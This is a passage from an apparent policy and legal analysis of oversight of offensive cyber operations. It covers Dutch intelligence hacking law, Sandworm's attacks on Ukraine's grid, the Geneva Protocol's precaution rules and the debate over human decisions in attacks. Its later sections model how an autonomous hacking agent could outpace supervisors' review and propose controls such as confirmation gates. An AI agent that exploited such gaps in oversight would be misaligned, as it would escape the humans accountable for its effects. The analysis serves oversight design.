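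Calibration may be the hardest of the three principles to delegate to an agent. The force often aims for what it calls cognitive effect, changing what adversaries believe or how far they trust their own systems. Whether such an operation stays proportionate depends on how particular people react, which nobody can predict from a list of permitted machines. Someone who understands the adversary has to judge the likely reaction beforehand and watch for the actual one.

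Specialists still disagree about how much these principles restrain anyone. In July 2026 the defence think tank RUSI published *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a collection edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026). One chapter, "The Illusion of Restraint", covers precision, accountability and calibration. Another looks at legal ways for private companies to take part in British offensive operations, as American companies are to do under Trump's memorandum of August 2026. Under the code, agencies that hack to collect information should already consider whether an outsider acting at their direction needs authorisation under the 2016 act. A company that ran an AI agent for GCHQ could therefore need a minister's decision and a judge's approval, as GCHQ's own staff do.

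## The Dutch change from prior approval to supervision during an operation

The Netherlands used to require a minister and an independent body to approve its hacking operations in advance, much as Britain does. In 2024 it moved part of that check from before the operation to during it. The change affects decisions about which machine to enter next and how much technical risk to take, both of which an AI agent would make constantly.

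The Netherlands has two intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. Two outside bodies check them. The TIB, a board of two experienced jurists and a technical expert, reviews permissions before the services use them. The CTIVD, a separate committee, supervises the services during and after their operations. Neither body runs operations or chooses targets.

### Permission under the 2017 act

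The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 lets the AIVD and the MIVD scan computers from outside and break into them. For either step, the AIVD first needs permission from the interior minister, and the MIVD from the defence minister. The TIB then decides whether the minister was right to give it. Its annual report for 2025 lists the tests: the hacking must be necessary, proportionate, as targeted as possible and the least intrusive method that would work, and the request must meet the act's formal requirements. The TIB's decision is binding. A permission usually lasts three months, and each renewal goes through the same review.

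The act also allows a service to reach its target through a third party's computer, such as one belonging to a hosting company or the target's IT supplier. The third party may have done nothing wrong and will probably never know. The TIB accepts this route in some circumstances but applies a stricter test of proportionality. It reports that in 2025 the services wanted to use their powers against such "non-targets" far more often than it thought acceptable. If the Dutch were spying on the army in the invented operation, the dialysis equipment supplier would be such a third party.

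A request to break in also had to describe the technical risks, for example that an exploit might crash the machine or leave it open to other intruders. The CTIVD (2020) lists this requirement in its framework for the hacking power, along with record-keeping and a duty to clean up afterwards.

In 2025 the TIB reviewed 4,615 requests to use the services' special powers, which include hacking, and refused 206 as unlawful. The services later resubmitted nearly 70 percent of those in a form that passed, often with a narrower use of the power. The board would not accept the rest, about one request a week, even after changes.

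### Servers that change faster than permissions

The services complained that this system was too slow for the opponents they most wanted to watch. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2022), the government's explanation of the bill that became the temporary act, opens by describing massive digital threats to the Netherlands. State hackers often work through rented servers and other people's hijacked devices, and can drop one and move to the next within hours. The TIB decides about 96 percent of requests within a week of the minister's permission, which is quick for a legal review but too slow if the hackers abandon the server before the decision.

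Describing technical risks in advance was also difficult, because a service often learns what software a machine runs, and what else depends on it, only after getting in. If the description has to be complete before entry, the service must either guess or keep submitting new requests.

The services already had a faster route for urgent cases. The minister can approve an operation orally, the service can start at once, and the TIB reviews the permission afterwards. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service may have to destroy everything it collected. But a minister still has to approve each new request, and the services used this route for only 2.9 percent of requests in 2025.

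### Which checks moved

The temporary act, *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (Staatsblad, 2024), took effect on 1 July 2024 and lapses after four years. Its hacking rules apply only to investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands or its interests. The ministers name Russia and China in particular. The 2017 act still governs everything else.

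| Decision | 2017 act | Temporary act |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning computers from outside | Minister, then TIB | Head of the service, with notice to the CTIVD |
| Breaking into a target's computer | Minister, then TIB | Minister, then TIB |
| Technical risks | Description in the request, which the TIB reviews | No such description required; CTIVD supervises during the operation |
| Another device that the same target uses | Generally a new request | Covered by the existing permission, with immediate notice to the CTIVD |
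| A new person or organisation | New request | New request |

A service may add a device only while the permission is in force. The person or organisation named in the permission must be using the device, and it must replace or supplement the one the service originally had permission to enter. If a Russian hacking group abandons one rented server and moves to another, the service can follow it immediately.

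Whether a device qualifies depends on who uses it, and the wording doesn't mention who owns it. A family's home router that the group has hijacked could therefore qualify, although the family is not a target. The dialysis company in the invented operation would not qualify, because the army buys from it but does not use its computers, so going through the company would need a permission that covered that route.

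The Dutch parliament kept prior approval (review in the loop) for the first choice of target, but replaced it with supervision during the operation (review on the loop) for technical risk and for lateral movement between a target's own devices. These labels describe what the TIB and the CTIVD do, not how closely operators supervise their software. The act doesn't name an official who must decide to add a device, or even require that a person make the decision. British law, by contrast, requires a named person to sign a change to a warrant.

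Prior approval still involves some assessment of technical risks. In 2025 the TIB rejected a hacking request from the MIVD under the temporary act because it left out risks that the board knew the service was aware of. The board reasoned that the minister could not judge whether the hacking was proportionate without knowing those risks. The CTIVD (2025) reports that the parties have also argued about how abstract a description of the risks may be. A minister who approves a target still has to know roughly what could go wrong, though the details can come later.

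### How the CTIVD can stop an operation

The CTIVD can look directly into the services' systems, and their staff must answer its questions. This access matters because the notices may contain little information. For example, when the head of a service approves a scan, the notice gives only a reference number and a date.

If the CTIVD thinks a scan, an added device or the handling of technical risks is unlawful, it can send the minister a provisional judgment with reasons. The minister has three days to respond. The CTIVD then makes a binding final judgment and can order the service to stop using the power, destroy the data it collected, or both. The minister has another three days to carry out the order, and must tell parliament about the judgment.

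The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the minister also requests interim relief, which suspends the order until a judge rules on the request.

So the formal procedure can take six days or more from the first objection to the stop. The CTIVD also cannot use it to overturn the original choice of target, which the minister and the TIB have already approved. Destroying data is a good remedy for copying too much, but it does not help the owner of a server that an exploit has crashed.

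### The first results

The new supervision started late because the CTIVD had too little office space and staff. In June 2025 it began checking technical risks and the addition of devices in a few operations, and in October it began doing so in all of them. The TIB would assess requests under the new rules only if the CTIVD could supervise the operations that followed, so in the meantime the services could barely use these parts of the act. The interior and defence ministers counted one pilot request on technical risks and three on adding devices (Ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie, 2025).

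The ministers nevertheless concluded from interviews inside the services that adding devices had made operations more effective. When a service asks to renew a hacking permission, it has to report what the operation has produced. From these reports, however, the TIB (2025) saw no significant extra yield from operations under the temporary act. Members of the liberal party D66 asked what the ministers' optimism was based on. Both the ministers and the TIB say it is too early for a full verdict, which seems right with so few cases.

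In 2025 the TIB received 70 requests that relied on the temporary act, 1.5 percent of the total. It found three of them unlawful, all from the MIVD. In one, the MIVD had not explained why the temporary act applied, so the TIB judged the request under the 2017 act, which did not allow what the MIVD wanted to do.

The temporary act slowed some reviews. Because the minister can now appeal, the TIB has to write out its full legal reasoning, and the ministers complained that a few decisions took more than four weeks. In one long-running case, the TIB expected to reject a renewal under the temporary act and feared that an appeal would interrupt the operation. It suggested that the service apply under the 2017 act instead, and approved that request at once.

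By December 2025 the CTIVD had not issued any binding judgments. It regards such judgments as a last resort and says milder interventions had worked, partly because the services knew it could go further. That is plausible, but its full supervision of hacking was then only two months old, and outsiders cannot check what the services changed after their conversations with the CTIVD.

Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the bill behind this change, which would have left him far less to assess in advance. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom also opposed the bill, arguing that supervision during an operation is a poor substitute for a check beforehand. This objection has some force even if the CTIVD does its job well, because the service has already entered someone's computer by the time the CTIVD reviews the operation. The TIB and the CTIVD are more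 comfortable with the change, provided that the CTIVD keeps its binding powers and gets the people and equipment it needs.

### The draft replacement law

In 2026 the government published a draft permanent law, the *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, for consultation. It would replace both existing acts and merge the TIB and the CTIVD into one body with separate sections for review and supervision. The TIB expects the law to take effect in the summer of 2028, about when the temporary act lapses.

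For most requests, the draft would keep prior review but move it earlier, so that the review section would see a request before the minister did. The section would normally have two weeks to decide. Permissions could last six months.

The draft would also create an exception for foreign organisations that work against the Netherlands, such as intelligence services or armies. The two ministers could designate an organisation for up to a year if the review section approved. Once an organisation is designated, the head of the AIVD or MIVD could approve the use of most special powers against it without a prior review each time. A request aimed at a particular person would have to explain that person's involvement with the organisation.

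This would go further than the temporary act, which let a service add devices but still required an outside check on each new person or organisation. Under a designation, the outside body would approve the organisation in advance, and the service would decide which people in it to target. That is fairly easy to accept when the target is an officer in a foreign hacking unit, but harder when it is a contractor who repairs the unit's printers.

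### An agent that enters a new system every five minutes

It isn't public whether the Dutch services use AI agents to hack. The CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* describes a study, announced in September 2025, of how the services use AI and automated data analysis. The study is meant to map these uses and their risks before the CTIVD decides whether to investigate their lawfulness.

Suppose a service has permission to hack a group of foreign state hackers and gives the work to an agent, which enters another of the group's devices every five minutes. The temporary act does not limit how many devices the service can add. The agent would add 288 a day, and the service would have to notify the CTIVD of each one immediately.

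Software could easily send the notices, but people would have to read them. The government promised the CTIVD ten extra full-time posts for its heavier duties. If ten people spent eight hours a day only on reading notices, they would have about 17 minutes per device. With ten such agents running, they would have less than two minutes, as little as GTG-1002's operators spent on their quickest review. In practice, the CTIVD looks for the largest risks instead of reading everything. To supervise unknown software flaws, it takes a sample from the services' systems at least every six months.

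Sampling can show whether a service generally follows the rules, but it will rarely catch a particular mistake before the agent moves on. The most likely mistake is about who uses a machine. For example, an agent might think a server is the group's own when it belongs to one of the group's victims. If the agent were right 98 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would still have a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake in its first 50 devices. It would make about six mistakes a day. One mistake can also lead to others, because the agent will look for its next target on the wrong machine.

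The formal power to stop an operation is slower still. In the six days the minister has to respond and then comply, the agent could enter another 1,728 devices. Although the CTIVD would be on the loop for the operation as a whole, it would be out of the loop for nearly every step. The service would need its own operator with the authority to stop the agent at once, and the agent would have to pause whenever the evidence about a machine's user was weak. The CTIVD could examine the threshold for pausing before the agent starts and then check the cases close to it, which is more manageable than reading 288 notices.

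The draft law's rules on automation could help. It defines a "risk application" as one whose results nobody can know in advance, which describes an AI agent well. Before putting such an application into use, a service would have to test its reliability, give its users instructions and get the minister's written permission. The draft exempts applications in common use in society, so a service might argue that an ordinary commercial agent is exempt, although such agents are not commonly used to break into computers.

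The draft also forbids the services from opening an investigation of a person or organisation solely because of automated results. When software identifies possible subjects for investigation, a person must assess the results before the service uses them to request permission to hack. These rules require a human decision when someone first becomes a target, but not when an agent that already has permission decides that the next server belongs to the same group.

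## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the decision to cause harm

The Dutch rules, like most of the British ones, concern breaking into computers to gather information. An intruder can use the same access to do harm, and people handled that step differently in three attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. Security researchers attribute all three to Sandworm, a Russian hacking group. *Industroyer2* (2022), by the Slovak security company ESET, reports that in 2020 the United States indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over attacks that included the 2016 grid attack.

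Attackers switched off the power on Ukraine's grid by hand in 2015, but left that step to software with a timer in 2016 and 2022. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to call off an attack if the facts change, which is harder when no person is controlling it.

### Three attacks

The first attack came on the afternoon of 23 December 2015. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on interviews with the victims' staff, reports that the intruders struck three regional electricity companies within 30 minutes and cut off about 225,000 customers. It says "multiple external humans" opened the circuit breakers remotely. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reports that one company's substations were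 off for three hours. SecurityWeek puts the longest outages at six hours. The attackers also wiped computers and wrecked substation equipment to slow the repairs. Part of the attack was automatic, because the attackers had reportedly scheduled a cut in the backup power for the companies' servers.

A year later, software called Industroyer cut the power at a substation near Kyiv. According to Slowik's *Anatomy of an Attack* (2018), the intruders entered the control network at the start of December 2016, explored it, and installed the software around the 16th and 17th. The software activated at a time written into its code, just before half past midnight on 18 December in Kyiv. Cherepanov and Lipovsky (2017), who analysed Industroyer at ESET, found the same activation date. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in an online guide from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, reports that the outage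 lasted more than an hour and cut Kyiv's electricity consumption by about a fifth.

According to Dragos, the American industrial security company where Slowik worked, the software also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Dragos believes the attackers wanted to create the conditions for physical destruction, but this part of the attack failed.

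The third attack came six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. The new software, Industroyer2, carried its list of target devices in its own code, so the attackers would have had to rebuild it for each victim. A timestamp suggests that they built this copy on 23 March 2022. On 8 April, at 15:02 UTC, an operator scheduled it to run at 16:10. Ukrainian officials said that defenders prevented a blackout that would have affected more than two million people. But the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia attempts to hack Ukrainian energy provider* cites leaked government documents, according to which the hackers briefly shut down nine substations.

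| Attack | Reach | Duration | What people decided at the moment of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | Which breakers to open, and whether to continue |
| 17–18 December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's consumption | More than an hour | Apparently nothing, since the software acted at a preset time |
| 8 April 2022 | More than two million people at risk | No outage, or a brief one at nine substations | Apparently nothing, since an operator had set the time 68 minutes earlier |

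The 2015 attack had people at the controls and still caused the longest outage of the three. The attackers also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls, so its customers couldn't report the outage. But the people at the controls could have stopped after the first few substations or left the other companies alone.

### From access to effect

SANS and E-ISAC treat the 2015 intrusion and the attack on the grid as two separate stages. The intruders had apparently been inside the companies' networks for more than six months before they operated a breaker. During that time they stole passwords and learned how each company's control system worked, as a spy would also do. They had also broken into three other Ukrainian organisations, some in other critical sectors, and CISA reports no effect on those organisations' operations.

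So someone chose to use some of this access to cause a blackout and left the rest unused. It isn't public who made that choice, or why. An intruder needs a password and a route to enter a control network, but judging whether to open a breaker requires knowing who would lose power, whether the hospital has a working generator, and how cold it will be that night. An official who approved the intrusion as espionage may never have asked about any of this. An intruder who has only copied files can also withdraw and leave the power on, whereas restoring electricity after an outage doesn't undo any injuries it caused.

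In 2015 the attackers opened the breakers from the screens that the companies' own staff used to run the grid. An AI agent that can read such a screen for intelligence may be one command away from causing a blackout, using the same account. A government that has approved only the reading should therefore withhold the agent's ability to send commands until someone has approved their effect. Telling the agent to "observe only" is a weaker safeguard, because the agent could still send commands if it did not follow the instruction.

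### Limits on harm in peacetime

The law of armed conflict applies to a planned blackout only if there is a war and the operation is part of it. By April 2022, both conditions were beyond doubt. They were less clear in 2015 and 2016, when Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east, but Russia denied being a party to the conflict and the attacks took place far from the front.

Outside war, the legal limits on such attacks are uncertain. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* describes a state that leaves tens of thousands of foreign households without power for days, with no injuries or physical damage. According to its analysis, it is doubtful that the blackout would be a use of force under the UN Charter. It would be unlawful intervention if the aim was to coerce the other government on a matter that government may decide freely, such as its foreign policy. Whether it would violate sovereignty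 is disputed. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure contrary to their obligations under international law, but that norm is voluntary and creates no separate prohibition.

The victim may respond with force in self-defence only if the operation amounts to an "armed attack", which normally requires grave effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017) reports in its commentary on Rule 71 that its experts disagreed about what qualifies. Some thought that severe effects on critical infrastructure would be enough even if nothing was destroyed. The manual, which the Tallinn centre sponsored, is influential but does not bind any state.

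These peacetime rules cover what an operation does and what it is for. They don't set out the checks that someone must make before causing the effect, so those checks come mainly from domestic rules, such as PPD-20's requirement that the president approve operations with significant consequences. The law of armed conflict addresses the decision more explicitly because it permits some harm to civilians and so has to regulate how an attacker decides to inflict it.

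### Which cyber operations count as attacks

The main wartime rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) consider these rules part of customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. Most of the detailed duties apply only to an "attack", meaning an act of violence against the adversary.

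Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies this definition to any cyber operation that an attacker can reasonably expect to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Because the test is expected harm, a failed operation can still be an attack. If the planners of the 2016 operation expected to destroy equipment by disabling the relays, they launched an attack even on the strictest view, although the equipment survived.

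States disagree about whether an operation that stops something working without breaking it counts as an attack. Israel requires physical damage. France counts an operation as an attack if the system no longer provides its service and the victim has to act to restore it. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states whose published positions mention the definition of attack. They classify 12 as accepting a broader definition that can include loss of function, six as requiring something like physical damage, and six as undecided. Published positions can also be ambiguous. New Zealand refers to loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", meaning an attack with physical force. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists New Zealand among the states that accept loss of function, while Biggio and Kastelic think New Zealand means only permanent loss.

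The Tallinn experts also disagreed about when loss of function counts as damage. Most thought it did if the victim had to replace physical components. Some of them would have included cases where the victim had to reinstall the operating system, and others thought any loss of function was enough, whatever caused it.

Under the majority's test, the 2015 blackout itself might not have been an attack, because staff restored the power by operating the grid manually. But the intruders had also corrupted small devices that passed commands to the substations, and SANS and E-ISAC describe these devices as unrecoverable. The need to replace them could therefore count for more than the loss of electricity to 225,000 customers. Someone who wanted to protect civilians probably wouldn't design the test this way.

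Counting indirect harm reduces the problem. Several states include foreseeable effects, such as the deaths of intensive-care patients when a hospital loses power. Israel gives the example of a power cut at a military airfield that planners expect to make an aircraft crash. A blackout can therefore count as an attack even under the narrow view, but only if someone has examined what depends on the power supply.

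Experts and states also disagree about whether data is one of the civilian "objects" that the protocol protects. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it was not, because data is intangible, but a minority wanted to protect at least the data that civilian life depends on. According to Biggio and Kastelic, only 11 states have taken up the question. Seven treat data as an object, two do not, and two want further study. The answer matters for the wiping software that accompanied all three attacks on the grid. If data is not an object and nothing else breaks, deleting a city's social security records might not count as an attack.

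If the agent in the hypothetical operation disabled the army's server in wartime without damaging the machine, France could call it an attack, but Israel probably would not. A government with allies on both sides would be wise to plan for the stricter duties that apply to attacks. In operations that don't count as attacks, commanders must still take constant care to spare civilians, but the law gives them much less guidance on how.

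### Distinction between military and civilian targets

Under the principle of distinction, a party may attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. To decide whether a substation qualifies, the attacker needs to know where its power goes, whether any of that power supports the enemy's forces, and what those forces would lose without it.

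A substation often supplies both a barracks and the surrounding town. Under Rule 101 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an object with both military and civilian uses is a military objective. That does not make the whole grid a target, because a substation elsewhere may have no military use. The attacker must also still consider the harm to the town under the principle of proportionality.

Information about a target can go out of date. *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (first edition, 2013) says that a civilian object used by the military becomes civilian again when that use ends, unless the military intends to use it again. In the manual's example, an informant reports that the enemy is using a university computer system. If planners cannot confirm that the use is continuing, they must not attack the system.

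The treaty requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object is civilian. The Tallinn experts could not agree that this presumption binds every state, so their rule on doubt requires only a "careful assessment". They did agree that having no means of finding out does not excuse an attack. The same reasoning applies to software that acts alone in a network its operators cannot see. If the operators could not establish what a machine was for before they lost contact, the loss of contact does not justify letting the software attack it on a guess.

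In 2022 the target list was at least 16 days old when the software was due to run. An army unit might move in that time during a war, though a barracks usually wouldn't. There is no public evidence of what military use, if any, Sandworm believed the substations had.

### Proportionality and civilian harm

The principle of proportionality forbids an attack on even a military objective if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

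To estimate the harm from a blackout, an attacker has to work out which homes, clinics and water pumps will lose power, which have backup supplies, and how long the outage will last. The duration depends partly on how quickly the victim can make repairs, so an attacker who also wipes computers and disables equipment to slow repairs, as in 2015, has to include the extra hours. Estimating the military advantage requires different information, such as whether a headquarters will lose its communications or start a generator.

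The dispute over whether data is an object affects what civilian harm planners must weigh against the military advantage of an attack. Biggio and Kastelic describe an attack on a grid that starts fires in two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding civilian social security records. Planners must count the damage to the civilian building and its machines in either case. If data is an object, they must also count the lost records, which may make the attack excessive.

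There is no formula for weighing hours without heating against military advantage, so two careful commanders could disagree, but their discretion has limits. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power plants and substations. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that, even at sites that were military objectives, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. Those strikes did far more damage than Sandworm's software, but the same reasoning would apply to a cyber attack with comparable effects.

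The commander needs good information when making the decision, and its legality depends on what was reasonably knowable then. A commander who made a sound estimate does not break the rule just because a generator unexpectedly fails. If someone learns before the attack that the generator is broken, the estimate has to change.

### Precautions under Article 57

Article 57 of the protocol turns these principles into steps. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 gives each step its own rule for cyber operations:

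| Duty | Tallinn rule | Information it needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | 114 | Who depends on the system | Throughout any military operation |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 115 | What the target is and how the enemy uses it | Before the attack, and again if the information may be out of date |
| Choose the method that minimises civilian harm | 116 | Other methods and their side effects | During planning |
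| Refrain if the harm would be excessive | 117 | Expected harm and military advantage | When deciding to attack |
| Choose the least dangerous of several similar targets | 118 | Other targets that offer a similar advantage | During planning |
| Cancel or suspend if the facts change | 119 | News about the target and the people around it | Until it is no longer possible to stop |
| Give warning if circumstances permit | 120 | Whether civilians can act on it, and whether it would ruin the attack | Before the attack |

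The duties to verify the target, choose the method and refrain from excessive harm fall on those who plan or decide upon an attack. That can include a junior officer, if the officer is the one choosing the target. The clause on cancelling names nobody. The Tallinn experts extended the duty to anyone who plans, approves or executes an attack, which would include the operator who scheduled Industroyer2 at 15:02. (Whether software could carry out these duties without a person is a dispute of its own, which the next section takes up.)

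A planner who has verified eight substations and estimated the harm from losing all of them may order a single attack on all eight, without a human approving each command. But if the software can find and add a ninth, nobody has verified that substation or counted the people it supplies.

### A timer and the duty to cancel

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In 2015 that would have been easy, because an operator who learned that a line supplied a hospital could have left its breaker closed. When the software runs on a timer, the attack goes ahead unless someone learns of the problem, understands that it matters, and can still reach the software to stop it.

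The 2022 operator had 68 minutes between creating the task and its scheduled start. The operator could presumably have cancelled the task just after creating it, but wiping software had started destroying other machines on the company's network at 14:58, four minutes before the task was created. ESET's account leaves unclear whether the attackers still had access by 16:00. If they did not, the last real decision about the blackout came well before the scheduled time.

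A delay is not unlawful in itself. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but it lands within a minute or so, and little is likely to change in that time. The longer the delay, the more the planners have to predict. Slowik found a copy of the 2016 software that was set for the morning of 20 December, more than two days after the blackout. The reports don't explain what it was meant to do. By that morning the company had already had two days to reroute power, so an estimate made before the first outage might have been useless.

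The duty arises only when something "becomes apparent", but that is a poor defence for an attacker who was not watching. Commanders must take constant care and do everything feasible to verify the target, which suggests that they have to keep watching when they can. They must also choose the method that does the least harm to civilians. If they could easily have kept the ability to stop the attack and chose not to, they would struggle to show that they had done so.

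Unlike a timer, an AI agent could check just before acting whether the substation had begun to supply a hospital, and stop if it had. But it would see only what was on the network, which might not show that a ceasefire had been signed an hour earlier, or that the army unit that made the substation a target had left. Someone who knows what is happening outside the network therefore has to be able to reach the agent.

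The safest arrangement is to make the agent wait for a fresh confirmation shortly before the effect and do nothing if none arrives. Losing the connection then stops the attack, whereas an agent on a timer would go ahead and its operators could no longer stop it. An agent on a network with no outside connection can't receive a confirmation. The planners could instead set a short expiry time, after which the agent may no longer act, and restrict it to equipment whose military use is unlikely to change, such as an air force's own radar. If they can do neither, they may have to use another method or give up the attack.

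In the hypothetical operation, such a confirmation would let an officer check that the server still schedules the army's supplies and that nothing civilian has come to depend on it. It would not be enough for shutting down the systems of the dialysis company, which is a separate target. Selling goods to an army does not by itself make a company's computers a military objective. Someone would first have to establish that these computers were one, find out how long the hospitals could manage without deliveries, and decide whether delaying the army's schedules further was worth the danger to patients.

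## Whether law or ethics requires a human to make the decision

Article 57 sets out what an attacker must check before and during an attack, but lawyers disagree about whether a person must do the checking. Suppose software could establish that a substation supplies a barracks, estimate the harm to the town around it, and call off the attack if a hospital came to depend on the same line. Some lawyers would say the attacker had met every duty. Others would say the attacker broke the law by leaving those judgments to a machine, even if the machine got them right.

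### The law as a test of results

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that the law does not require human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. Eric Talbot Jensen is an American law professor who worked on both Tallinn manuals. He reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis but not who or what must carry it out. He reasons that the rules exist to protect civilians, who gain nothing from a human decision if a machine would have made a better one. He also points out that states have never agreed on a rule requiring human control.

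The US government has taken a similar position. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said that human control can help an attacker follow the rules but is "not, and should not be, an end in itself".

Jensen accepts that a state may not use a system that can't tell military from civilian targets or weigh the harm to civilians, and he doesn't claim that machines are already good enough at this. An autonomous cyber weapon must also be able to stop an attack, whether the reason to stop comes from outside or from what the weapon itself detects. Software that runs on a timer and that nobody can reach would seem to fail this test. But Jensen accepts that nobody can recall a missile, so a government might reply that it launched the attack when it set the timer.

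Results are hard to judge because some of these rules have no agreed right answer. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that terms such as "excessive" may be vague on purpose, to leave room for context or to let commanders defend their decisions later. A machine would have to learn such terms from precisely labelled examples, which are almost impossible to produce. An engineer can test whether an agent recognises a mail server, but has no agreed answer for testing whether it correctly judges how many hours without heating are excessive.

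Jensen could reply that commanders' estimates can't be checked against known correct answers either, and that the law accepts those estimates if they are reasonable. A military could give an agent and a panel of experienced commanders the same invented cases and compare their answers, but this would provide useful evidence only about the kinds of case that someone had thought to invent. Jensen's argument is therefore more convincing for identifying a target than for weighing harm against advantage.

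### Duties that fall on people

In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, reads that law as requiring context-specific judgments by those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. The ICRC says any AI they use must leave them able to make those judgments, and it expressly includes AI in cyber weapons. Greece and Germany have also said that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets.

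This view assumes that "those who plan or decide" means people, and that they must judge each specific attack, because a target's military use and the civilians near it can change from day to day. A commander who has approved only a general method has not yet made that judgment.

The drafting history only weakly supports the premise that the phrase refers to people. Delegates in the 1970s argued about which people it covered. Switzerland worried that it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, while most delegations wanted one rule that also covered a low-ranking officer in close combat. The delegates assumed that humans would decide, but they had no reason to consider whether software could.

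Jensen's best answer to the ICRC is an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. In it, an F-16 pilot bombs an enemy position in poor weather without seeing it. The pilot relies on a briefing, the aircraft's computer and checks that others made, and does no legal analysis. Ekelhof concludes that control in modern targeting is spread over many people. Jensen argues that the duties can likewise fall on the commanders who send an autonomous system into battle and on those who develop, review and approve it.

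But in Ekelhof's example, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed the target before the pilot took off. If an agent picks its own server, perhaps nobody has reviewed it. The ICRC can therefore accept the pilot but object to the agent. It could also accept an agent that attacks a server people have checked, as long as little can change between the check and the attack. Its 2018 paper on ethics calls for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack, but that does not require the user to approve every command.

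Liivoja and Väljataga's position, that people hold the duty but may entrust the assessment to a capable system, lies between Jensen's and the ICRC's.

### Control that depends on the context

Britain told the Geneva talks in 2019 that human control comes from many safeguards throughout a weapon's life, including its design, testing and operating limits. How directly a person must be involved then depends on the system, the setting and the users' abilities. Britain thought human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable.

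One objection is that a government could call almost any arrangement appropriate to its context. Jensen cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reports that several states found the related idea of "meaningful human control" too vague and subjective. States also have not agreed on the level at which this control must occur. The commander who writes the rules of engagement, the commander who orders an attack and the operator who carries it out all exercise some control. Safeguards from the design stage also can't establish who is using a particular server at the time of an attack.

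A flexible standard can still be strict if a government says in advance which facts require more human control. Courts do something similar when they ask whether a person took reasonable care. In a cyber operation, the relevant facts would include how long ago a person last checked the target, whether anyone can still reach the agent, whether civilians also use the system, and how easily the victim could restore it.

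If the invented operation took place in a war and counted as an attack, the three views would probably lead to these results:

| View | The agent disables the army server | The agent also shuts down the dialysis company |
|---|---|---|
| The law tests results | Lawful if the checks on the target and the harm are good enough, whoever makes them | Lawful on the same condition, which is much harder to meet |
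| The duties fall on people | Lawful if a person has assessed this server and the facts still hold | Unlawful unless a person has assessed the company as a separate target |
| Control depends on context | Limits set in advance may be enough | Probably needs a new human decision, because hospitals depend on the company |

The views are closer than their supporters make them sound. They all allow an agent to run commands without an officer approving each one, but forbid a government from using an agent that can't tell a clinic from a barracks. They differ mainly over whether a person must have considered the particular target or only the system that will find it.

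### Operations that are not attacks

All this concerns attacks in war. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by the Dutch officers and scholars Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, reasonably assumes that the vast majority of offensive cyber operations take place outside armed conflict. For those operations, any rule that a particular person must make the decision has to come from domestic law.

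The dispute over what counts as an attack causes a similar problem in wartime. Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allies that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. One accepts the duties that go with an attack and the other does not, although the harm to civilians is identical. Pouw and Pijpers worry that states will design operations to stay just below the threshold for an attack. Most of the legal argument for a human decision would then not apply to those operations.

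### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which says that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The principle does not require a person to make each decision, since a commander can be responsible for a choice that software made.

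The ICRC wants a treaty to go further, and in August 2026 it published a working paper on what the treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026). Its proposals since 2021 have included banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the targets, duration and area of use of the rest.

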